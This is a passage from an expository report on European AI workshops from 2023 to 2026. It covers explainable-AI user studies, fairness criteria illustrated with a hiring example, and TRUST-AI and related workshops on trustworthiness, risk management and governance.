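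At the same workshop, Richter, Schütze and colleagues presented *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding*. They asked 49 people to spend five minutes recalling a frightening or a happy event. Participants then made a choice in a lottery, and a virtual agent called Flobi estimated how willing they were to take risks. Flobi used an interpretable model that added up points from a questionnaire, and it went through the answers one by one. It told some people, for example, that their left-leaning politics presumably made them less inclined to take risks. Software estimated from participants' faces how agitated they were during each explanation. Afterwards, participants had to recall the factors and indicate whether each had raised or lowered the estimate.

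The team analysed data from 43 people. The emotion they had recalled made no clear difference to memory (p = .75) or understanding (p = .17). However, signs of agitation during an explanation were associated with poorer understanding of it (p = .022). Each extra unit of agitation was associated with about 27% lower odds of a correct answer (coefficient −0.31). This is weak evidence that agitation impairs understanding, since a confusing explanation could itself agitate people, and the team ran many tests on a small group. Their measure of understanding was also largely a memory test.

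Because of a programming error, Flobi gave most participants a wrong account of how their attitude to the future had counted. When asked later, 80% of the fear group and 57% of the happy group agreed with the wrong account. People can evidently remember an explanation well without noticing that it is false.

### Arguments and structured knowledge

The organisers of ArgXAI, the workshop on argumentation for XAI, start from how people justify decisions to each other. In computational argumentation, a program represents claims as points in a network and marks which ones support or attack others. *Call for papers* (Rago, 2025) invited researchers from this field and from XAI to the third edition, which Antonio Rago ran in Bologna with Timotheus Kampik, Kristijonas Čyras and Oana Cocarascu. The 2024 workshop ArgNLE dealt with arguments as explanations in ordinary language.

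Other workshops covered explanations that draw their content from structured knowledge. DAO-XAI, also held in 2024, was about ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of a field's concepts and the relations between them. In 2025, Roberto Barile, Claudia d'Amato and five colleagues ran XAI-KRKG, a workshop on knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "a salary is a kind of income". They hoped that such knowledge would make explanations clearer and more relevant, and that XAI methods could help people check and improve the graphs. They held a sister workshop that year at ESWC, a conference on the semantic web.

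Background knowledge can make an explanation easier to follow, but it can also make a bad decision look reasonable. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (ArgXAI 2025), Feustel, Schindler and colleagues describe a chatbot they built to explain a random forest's decisions on loans and diabetes risk. In their sample conversation about a refused loan, the user asks for the main reasons, and the chatbot shows a chart of Shapley values in which the current account matters most. It offers to explain why, then says that lenders often like to see income paid directly into the account. This argument came from a collection of texts about lending, so it may have nothing to do with how the model used the account. Later the user asks how the length of the loan affects the decision, and the chatbot replies with a remark about the loan's purpose instead.

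The team recruited 80 English speakers in Britain. Half used a model trained on correct data and half used one trained on the same data with every answer reversed. Each participant had one conversation about loans and one about diabetes, with background arguments available in only one of them. Feustel and colleagues expected the arguments to expose the reversed model's mistakes. The table gives participants' average agreement with the model's decisions on a five-point scale, with the number of conversations in brackets.

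| Decision and model | No arguments requested | Arguments requested |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, correct model | 3.56 (25) | 3.67 (15) |
| Loan, reversed model | 3.30 (27) | 4.15 (13) |
| Diabetes, correct model | 3.62 (24) | 4.19 (16) |
| Diabetes, reversed model | 3.13 (23) | 3.12 (17) |

Only the difference for the reversed loan model remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .03), and it was opposite to what the team expected. People who had asked for arguments agreed more with a model that was systematically wrong. The finding is based on 13 conversations, and the comparison was not fully random, because the group without arguments included people who could have asked for them and didn't. Those who asked may already have been more willing to be persuaded.

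Participants also asked for a counterfactual less often when background arguments were on offer, in 36% of conversations compared with 71% without them. This could leave a refused applicant worse off, because a counterfactual can point to something to change, while an argument about why lenders care about savings mostly justifies the refusal.

### Medicine, industry and space

Some workshops have focused on a field of use rather than a method. XAI^3 had separate tracks for medicine, industry and future challenges in 2023. Its organisers wrote that problems with explainability had severely limited the use of AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare. EXPLIMED, on medicine, followed in 2024 and 2025. Gabriella Casalino and four colleagues organised the second edition. Jakub Nalepa and six colleagues organised EASi, on space, in 2025. EXPLIMED and EASi held a joint one-day workshop in Bremen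 in 2026.

Medicine and satellite operations are a reasonable pairing because mistakes in both fields have serious consequences and the people in charge are usually experts in something other than AI. But they have different ways to check an explanation. A doctor can compare it with the patient in the room, whereas an engineer can compare it only with the data the satellite sends back.

A good test of an explanation for doctors therefore has to involve doctors, but researchers do not always recruit them. The method in the car accident study first appeared at EXPLIMED 2024 in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on medical examples. Participants found its explanations significantly more useful than those of a rival method. However, according to Babakov and colleagues, the 25 participants had backgrounds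 in computer science and engineering, so the result provides little evidence about whether the explanations would help in a hospital.

### How to judge an explanation

In 2025, Hendrik Baier, Mark Towers, Yingqian Zhang and Balint Gyevnar organised EXCD, a half-day workshop on evaluating explanations. In their call for papers, published on EasyChair as *EXCD-ECAI25*, they complained that many articles offer "only anecdotal evidence" and that the field has no agreed measures or standard baselines. They were particularly interested in systems that plan or learn sequences of actions. An explanation of such a system may have to cover a whole course of action and its alternatives, which makes it harder to score than an explanation of a single prediction.

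Researchers can evaluate explanations with computed measures or by testing them on people. Computed measures are easy to run and repeatable, but Cimiano and colleagues objected that they show little about whether an explanation helps anybody. They gave validity and proximity as examples. A counterfactual is valid if the suggested change would reverse the decision, and it has high proximity if the change is small. "You would have got the loan if you were two years younger" could score well on both and still be useless to Maria, because she cannot change her age.

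Tests on people can also mislead. In a talk summarised in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow recalled that the original vision of XAI in 2016 was for explanations to lead to appropriate trust. Babakov and colleagues instead asked whether the explanation increased trust. With the reversed loan model, more agreement meant people were doing worse.

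Asking people whether an explanation is accurate may not help much either. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues had 20 people compare a chatbot's fixed, template-based answers with answers a large language model wrote from the same information. The language model's answers scored higher for coherence, plausibility and usefulness. Lay raters also thought them more accurate than the templates, while experts thought them less accurate. But raters within each group hardly agreed on accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the three most consistent experts reached 0.018 and the three most consistent lay raters 0.036. With so little agreement, researchers would do better to check the facts in an explanation directly against the model.

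EXCD did not return under its own name in 2026. When IJCAI and ECAI are held jointly, the long-running IJCAI workshop on XAI serves as the general meeting on explanation. It was on the programme in 2018, 2022 and 2026, and ran for two days in Bremen. Its listed organisers there were Baier, Tobias Huber, Sarath Sreedharan, Katharina Weitz and Stylianos Loukas Vasileiou, so at least one of EXCD's founders continued this work there. MAI-XAI, ArgXAI, UCEX-XAI and XAI-KRKG were also absent from the 2026 list.

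### Transparency for the people affected

CLEAR, a workshop on engineering and evaluating transparency, did return. Themis Dimitra Xanthopoulou of Umeå University founded it in 2025 with five colleagues from computing and law. The organisers see transparency as a relation between information and the people who use, audit or are affected by a system, and object to treating it as a property of the system itself. The bank's auditor, a court and Maria would each need different information about the same refusal, so a document that satisfies the auditor may be useless to Maria.

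The seven papers of 2025 ranged more widely than this idea. One compared credit risk models from Australia, Germany and Taiwan, another dealt with assessments under the EU AI Act, and a third with labelling layers of soil. For 2026 the organisers proposed to start from what people need to know and to involve them in working it out. Researchers can then check whether people got the information they needed. The proposal doesn't settle what happens when needs conflict, for instance when a bank wants to keep its model secret. Anna Monreale discussed a related conflict, between explanation and privacy, in an invited talk listed in *The Schedule* of MAI-XAI 2025.

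### Miller's objection

Tim Miller of the University of Queensland thinks much of the field is working on the wrong design. At the joint conference in Vienna in 2022, he gave a keynote on whether "the inmates" were still in charge of the asylum, subtitled "Explainable AI is dead, long live Explainable AI!" (Smith, 2022, *What's coming up at IJCAI-ECAI 2022?*). By "the inmates" he meant AI researchers, whom he and two co-authors had accused in 2017 of designing explanations for themselves rather than for users.

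Miller set out the argument in a 2023 paper that reused the subtitle. Usually, a system recommends an answer and then justifies it. The person making the decision can accept or reject the recommendation but gets little help weighing the alternatives. Some people follow the system even when it is wrong, while others ignore it even when it is right, and justifying one answer doesn't reliably correct either habit.

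Miller proposes "evaluative AI" as an alternative. The person names the options, and the software gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any. For example, a loan officer might be considering whether to offer Maria a full loan, a smaller loan or no loan. The software would show how her income, savings and debts count for or against each option, and the officer would decide.

This design requires more effort from the officer, who may have forty applications to review in a morning. Someone also still has to choose what counts as evidence, and a one-sided selection could steer the decision as effectively as a recommendation. The design also does little for Maria once the bank has refused her, or for anyone facing a system that decides without a human. Miller's proposal is about supporting the person making a decision, while many of the workshops also deal with the people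 affected by decisions.

Miller helped to organise both editions of MAI-XAI, so the later workshops could have taken up his proposal. Both prefaces share his concern for users, but neither adopts evaluative AI, and both still describe the task as explaining decisions that a system has made. The car accident study also gave the prediction first and the reasons afterwards. ArgXAI came closer, because a network of supporting and attacking arguments is a natural way to lay out evidence on both sides. However, the loan chatbot's arguments were about why a factor such as savings matters to lenders, and users saw them only after the model's decision. The higher agreement with the reversed model is what we would expect if Miller's objection is right, though the study had no evaluative version for comparison. A direct test would give loan officers the same applications under both designs, include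 some wrong predictions, and count how many bad decisions the officers made.

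## The workshops on fairness, human-centred AI and trustworthiness

Maria can learn from an explanation why the bank refused her loan, but to find out whether the bank treats people like her worse than others, somebody has to compare its decisions across groups of applicants. The AEQUITAS workshops, held at ECAI from 2023 to 2025, were about such comparisons and what to do when they reveal discrimination. The workshops on human-centred and trustworthy AI also covered fairness, as one of several things people should be able to expect from a system.

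### Two measures of fairness

Researchers measure fairness in several ways, and two of the simplest are demographic parity and equal opportunity. An employer meets demographic parity by hiring the same share of applicants from each group. Equal opportunity requires the employer to hire the same share of the *qualified* applicants from each group. With *S* for being selected, *Q* for being qualified, and *A* and *B* for the two groups, the criteria are:

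$$\text{Demographic parity:}\quad P(S\mid A)=P(S\mid B)$$

$$\text{Equal opportunity:}\quad P(S\mid Q,A)=P(S\mid Q,B)$$

In an invented example, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 60 jobs. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. The table shows three ways to fill the jobs.

| Plan | Hired from A | Hired from B | Share of all applicants hired (A / B) | Share of qualified applicants hired (A / B) |
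|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, qualified first | 30 qualified | 20 qualified, 10 unqualified | 30% / 30% | 60% / 100% |
| Qualified people only | 43 qualified | 17 qualified | 43% / 17% | 86% / 85% |
| Both criteria at once | 30 qualified | 12 qualified, 18 unqualified | 30% / 30% | 60% / 60% |

The first plan meets demographic parity, but 20 qualified people in group A miss out while every qualified person in group B gets a job. The second comes as close to equal opportunity as whole numbers allow, but applicants from group A are two and a half times as likely to be hired as those from group B. The third meets both criteria, but only because the employer hires 18 unqualified people from group B ahead of eight qualified people from the same group. The criteria conflict because jobs are scarce. With 100 jobs, the employer could hire 50 people from each group, including everyone who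 is qualified, and meet both criteria.

The better criterion depends partly on how much one trusts the label "qualified". If the label comes from past managers' ratings, any prejudice in those ratings carries over into equal opportunity. Demographic parity avoids this problem by ignoring qualifications, which is a drawback when the label is accurate and the job is one such as surgery.

### AEQUITAS

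The first AEQUITAS workshop took place in Kraków on 1 October 2023. Roberta Calegari and Michela Milano of the University of Bologna edited *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI* (2023) with Andrea Aler Tubella and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Gabriel González Castañé of University College Cork. According to the *Preface* by Calegari, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2023), the workshop had 12 presentations on technical, social and legal aspects of fairness and bias. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* planned to publish extended versions of selected papers in a special track, *Fairness and Bias in AI*.

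The AEQUITAS workshop shares its name with the EU project that organised it, "Assessment and Engineering of eQuitable, Unbiased, Impartial and Trustworthy AI Systems". The project offers a method and tools for finding and reducing discrimination at each stage of a system's development, according to AI-on-Demand's *AEQUITAS* (2025), an article on a European platform for AI research.

In her call for the second edition, Calegari (2024), in *[ECAI 2024] AEQUITAS Workshop on Fairness and bias in AI*, warned that AI systems could amplify growing inequality. But she also saw automation as an opportunity, because formalising a decision requires an organisation to examine how it has been making that decision. She wrote that researchers still did not know which "socio-technical" remedies (changes to software and to the institutions around it) were both feasible and justified.

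In the hiring example, a technical remedy would be to build one of the two criteria into the software. A social remedy might start by asking why only 20 people in group B count as qualified. Perhaps people in group B had less access to training, or the employer demands a certificate that the job doesn't require. No adjustment to the software would fix either problem, though it could hide them by making the hiring figures look equal.

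Three papers from the 2024 workshop, which took place on 20 October, give an idea of the range. APICe's *Aequitas 2024*, a page on a University of Bologna research website, lists them:

- Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues presented FaUCI, a method that enforces fairness by adding a constraint to the learning process. With methods of this kind, a model pays a penalty during training for unequal results as well as for wrong ones.
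- Giuliani, Misino and colleagues worked on long-term fairness in rankings when the sensitive attribute is continuous. Age is an example. The two criteria above compare groups, and with age somebody first has to decide where one group ends and the next begins.
- Marrero and colleagues applied ideas about equality of opportunity to educational achievement, which is close to the question of why fewer people in one group qualify.

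Calegari and Dignum stayed with the series throughout. Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork chaired the 2024 edition with them, and Payal Arora of Utrecht University joined them as an editor of *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI* (2026), which came from the meeting in Bologna on 26 October 2025. The 2025 call for papers repeats the 2024 list of topics and adds one item, "inclusive AI and cultural representation".

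AEQUITAS is not on the 2026 programme. The selection committee that year could merge similar proposals, so its absence doesn't show that the series has ended. The programme still included a session on fairness, bias and explainability, at TRUST-AI in Bremen. González Castañé, one of the editors of the first AEQUITAS proceedings, was on TRUST-AI's committee.

### NeHuAI and human-centred AI

Human-centred AI is broader than fairness. It covers designing systems around people's needs and making sure people can understand, question and overrule them. The *1st International Workshop on New Foundations for Human-Centered AI* (NeHuAI, 2020) focused on which scientific and technical gaps researchers had to close before AI could be human-centred in the sense of the 2019 European guidelines. It took place online on 4 September, with free registration.

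The organisers argued that many of the most popular methods did not meet the guidelines, and took deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, as their main example. Such systems could explain their results only to a very limited extent, which limited transparency and accountability. They also lacked robustness because, in most cases, nobody could formally verify that they were correct or establish where they would stop working. And people could not question or influence their decisions collaboratively, as human agency and oversight would require. The organisers did not say how well deep learning met the other three of the seven requirements, which were privacy, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. The gaps there may result less from missing science than from companies' choices.

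Two EU projects, AI4EU and Humane-AI, ran the workshop and supplied two of the three keynotes. Teresa Scantamburlo first presented the guidelines. Alessandro Saffiotti then gave the view of AI4EU, which was building a European platform for AI, and Paul Lukowicz gave the view of Humane-AI, which was preparing a research agenda for human-centred AI. A group exercise called a "virtual brain walk" followed in the afternoon.

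The proceedings have eight full papers and seven short ones, according to *NeHuAI@ECAI 2020* (2020), an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. In one full paper, Thomas Hellström, Virginia Dignum and Suna Bensch asked what bias in machine learning is good for. The term can also mean the assumptions a program needs to generalise from examples. Without any such assumptions, a program could only memorise its data, so an engineer cannot simply remove all bias. In another full paper, Luc Steels, later a founder of VALE, argued that human-centric AI needs personal dynamic memories to deal with meaning and understanding. Other papers covered robots that accompany people, musicians and AI performing together, and counting vehicles with several cameras, though the last is hard to connect with the workshop's question.

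NeHuAI did not return under that name. TRUST-AI's organisers later took a human-centred approach to trustworthiness, but the term did not reappear in a workshop title until 2026, with RobustifAI, a one-day meeting on making generative AI "reliable, safe, and human-centric".

### TRUST-AI

TRUST-AI is the broadest of these workshops. Its organisers define trustworthiness to include a system's technical qualities, its effects on business and society, and its compliance with ethical and legal requirements, and they consider all of these over the system's whole lifetime. Asbjørn Følstad of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and six colleagues from other organisations ran the first edition in Bologna on 25 and 26 October 2025. THEMIS 5.0, an EU project on human-centred trustworthiness in decision support, supported both editions.

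More than 150 conference participants expressed interest in the first workshop, according to *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2025* (2025). The organisers received 49 short papers of up to about nine pages and 11 briefer position papers. They accepted 37 short papers, seven without changes, 15 after minor revision and 15 after major revision. They also accepted eight position papers, bringing the total to 45 of 60 (75%), close to the 79% for the third VALE volume.

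The organisers of the second edition, held on 15 and 16 August 2026, received 45 papers and sent 38 to reviewers, according to *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2026* (2026). They accepted 22 of the 30 short papers under review, eight after minor revision and 14 after major revision. Submissions fell by a quarter, even though the joint conference in Bremen had a worldwide audience. Competition from SAFER, RobustifAI and ETHICAIA, none of which had been on the 2025 programme, may be one reason.

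The 2025 TRUST-AI meeting lasted a day and a half, according to its website. The share of workshop days given earlier for 2025 counts it as half a day, so that share is slightly too low and the recovery in 2026 was slightly smaller than it seemed.

Some of the work at TRUST-AI treats trustworthiness as risk management. An organisation lists what could go wrong with a system, judges how likely and serious each problem is, deals with the worst ones and repeats the exercise as the system or its use changes. For hiring software, the list might include a model that favours one group of applicants, a leak of applicants' data and managers who approve every recommendation without reading it. Samuel Senior and workshop co-organiser Steve Taylor presented a partly automated way to assess such risks in AI systems connected to physical equipment. Jazayeri and colleagues proposed a risk index for organisations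 that are considering AI. In 2026, the organisers invited papers on risk management and held a session on risk assessment, governance and regulation.

This approach gives an organisation a practical starting point, but someone still has to decide which harms to list and how much each one matters. An employer may consider a lawsuit worse than a qualified applicant missing an opportunity, but the applicant would probably disagree.

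### Can disciplines share a definition of trust?

By this report's count from the workshop's list, 22 of the 45 papers accepted for TRUST-AI in 2025 have some form of the word "trust" in their titles. They apply it to different things. Ouattara and colleagues measured the trustworthiness of a dataset. Motzkus and colleagues asked whether they could trust a model that predicts trajectories, and Käsbohrer, Barz-Cech and Jiang defended a "right to distrust" clinical AI.

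*Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* is by six researchers from two universities in Hamburg, including Tropmann-Frick and Gille. In it, an expert from each of four disciplines describes how that discipline understands trust.

Computer scientists break trustworthiness down into properties they can measure, such as fairness, robustness and privacy, but these can conflict. Making a system fairer between groups may make it less fair between individuals, as when the employer in the example passes over eight qualified people to meet both group criteria. Making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy, and privacy guarantees can make it harder to explain. Trustworthiness as a whole and human-centredness are only partly measurable.

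The sociology section starts with Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a way to cope with a world too complex to check. A person who trusts somebody decides to stop looking for more information and accepts the risk of disappointment. Anthony Giddens added that trust in a person can differ from trust in an institution. For example, a patient may distrust a hospital but trust one of its doctors. For AI, the sociologists recommend "calibrated" trust, which depends on how reliable a system is at a particular task. If a program gets 95% of routine applications right but only 60% of unusual ones, a manager with calibrated trust would spend most of the checking time on the unusual ones.

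Philosophers usually set three conditions for trust. The person who trusts relies on somebody to be competent, relies on them to be willing to do what is expected, and is vulnerable if they don't. Software can't meet the second condition because it has no will, so when it fails, people may be disappointed but have not been betrayed. On this view, people can rely on AI but can trust only those who design, sell and use it, since only people can answer for what went wrong.

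EU law ties trust closely to risk. The AI Act rests on the assumption that people will trust AI if its risks are absent or noticeably smaller. According to the legal section, this is doubtful, because acceptable risk may be necessary for trust but not enough. Trustworthiness is central to the Act, but the word appears in only two of its binding articles, one stating the Act's purpose and the other on voluntary codes of conduct.

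At the TRUST-AI workshop, Tropmann-Frick and colleagues concluded that a single definition of trust is nearly impossible. They suggested treating trust as a "boundary concept", a term loose enough for people from different fields to share while each keeps their own meaning. They preferred to speak of "responsible" AI, because "trustworthiness" risks suggesting that trust is a measurable property of technology.

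The proposal explains how a computer scientist and a lawyer can work on the same project without first agreeing on a definition, but it leaves a disagreement within the paper unresolved. The sociologists are willing to call a user's attitude to a chatbot interpersonal trust, while the philosophers think this is a mistake. The disagreement matters in practice because a company that advertises "trustworthy" hiring software can draw attention away from the managers who answer for the software's decisions. The philosophers' distinction keeps attention on those managers. The sociologists can reply that people treat chatbots much as they treat other people, and that designers need to understand this whether or not it is a mistake.

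Two accounts by participants suggest that the audience had similar doubts. R-AIMS, the research initiative that presented the paper, reported reactions ranging from encouragement to critical remarks about how to define trust and put it into practice. Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), in *RAI in Bologna*, wrote that most participants already knew how hard it was to agree on a vocabulary across disciplines. The organisers had put people into random teams and given them less than two hours to finish a joint proposal. After that, the three felt that a shared language was like "a survival skill". They thought researchers had to turn trustworthiness into something they could assess. When they presented their own scheme for assessing explanations, listeners asked whether anyone could apply its non-technical parts on a large scale.

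That question is also a difficulty for the boundary concept. Team members can discuss "trust" while meaning different things by it, but an auditor who has to pass or fail a system needs one criterion. Standards bodies may supply it before the disciplines agree. At the Bremen conference, two weeks after most of the AI Act became applicable, Jeroen Delfos of the European Commission stressed that technical standards would give organisations a clear way to show that they comply, according to *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a daily report by the German Informatics Society (GI). He also explained that the Act's rule on human oversight requires developers to design the system so that people can monitor it, trace what it did and intervene, but doesn't require a person at every step of a decision. An auditor can check this requirement, though it is much narrower than trust.

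### From principles to practice

Several smaller workshops were about putting ethical principles into practice, among them RAAIT and EGAI in 2023 and AIEB in 2024.

More is known about ETHICAIA, a one-day workshop in 2026 on AI in medical care. In *Ethics in clinical AI applications*, its organisers wrote that they wanted researchers to consider ethics while designing and testing a model rather than afterwards. They also connected ethics with robustness, which engineers often treat as purely technical, because a model that performs poorly on unfamiliar data may mainly harm vulnerable groups of patients. Synthetic data, which a program generates to imitate real records, could fill gaps and protect privacy, but it could also reproduce those records' biases.

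SAFER, also in 2026, had the most concrete goal of these workshops, as it set out to produce a roadmap for trustworthy AI agents. Researchers, companies, policymakers and students were to use position papers and structured discussion to work towards a shared view of the risks, opportunities and forms of governance, according to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which co-organised the workshop. The committee for a public panel on the same evening, 16 August, included Mark Maybury (chair), Francesca Rossi and Wolfgang Wahlster, according to IJCAI's *Outreach*.

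The panel brought together Wahlster, Stuart Battersby of the software company Red Hat, Josephine Liu of the computing society ACM and Mihai Christodorescu of Google. They discussed open-source approaches to safety and how governance could keep up with fast-changing systems. GI summed up their message as a call for thoughtful governance, transparency and collaboration alongside technical work. Few people at the conference would have disagreed with that, but a roadmap would also need to assign responsibilities and deadlines. No such roadmap appears to have been published by early December 2026.
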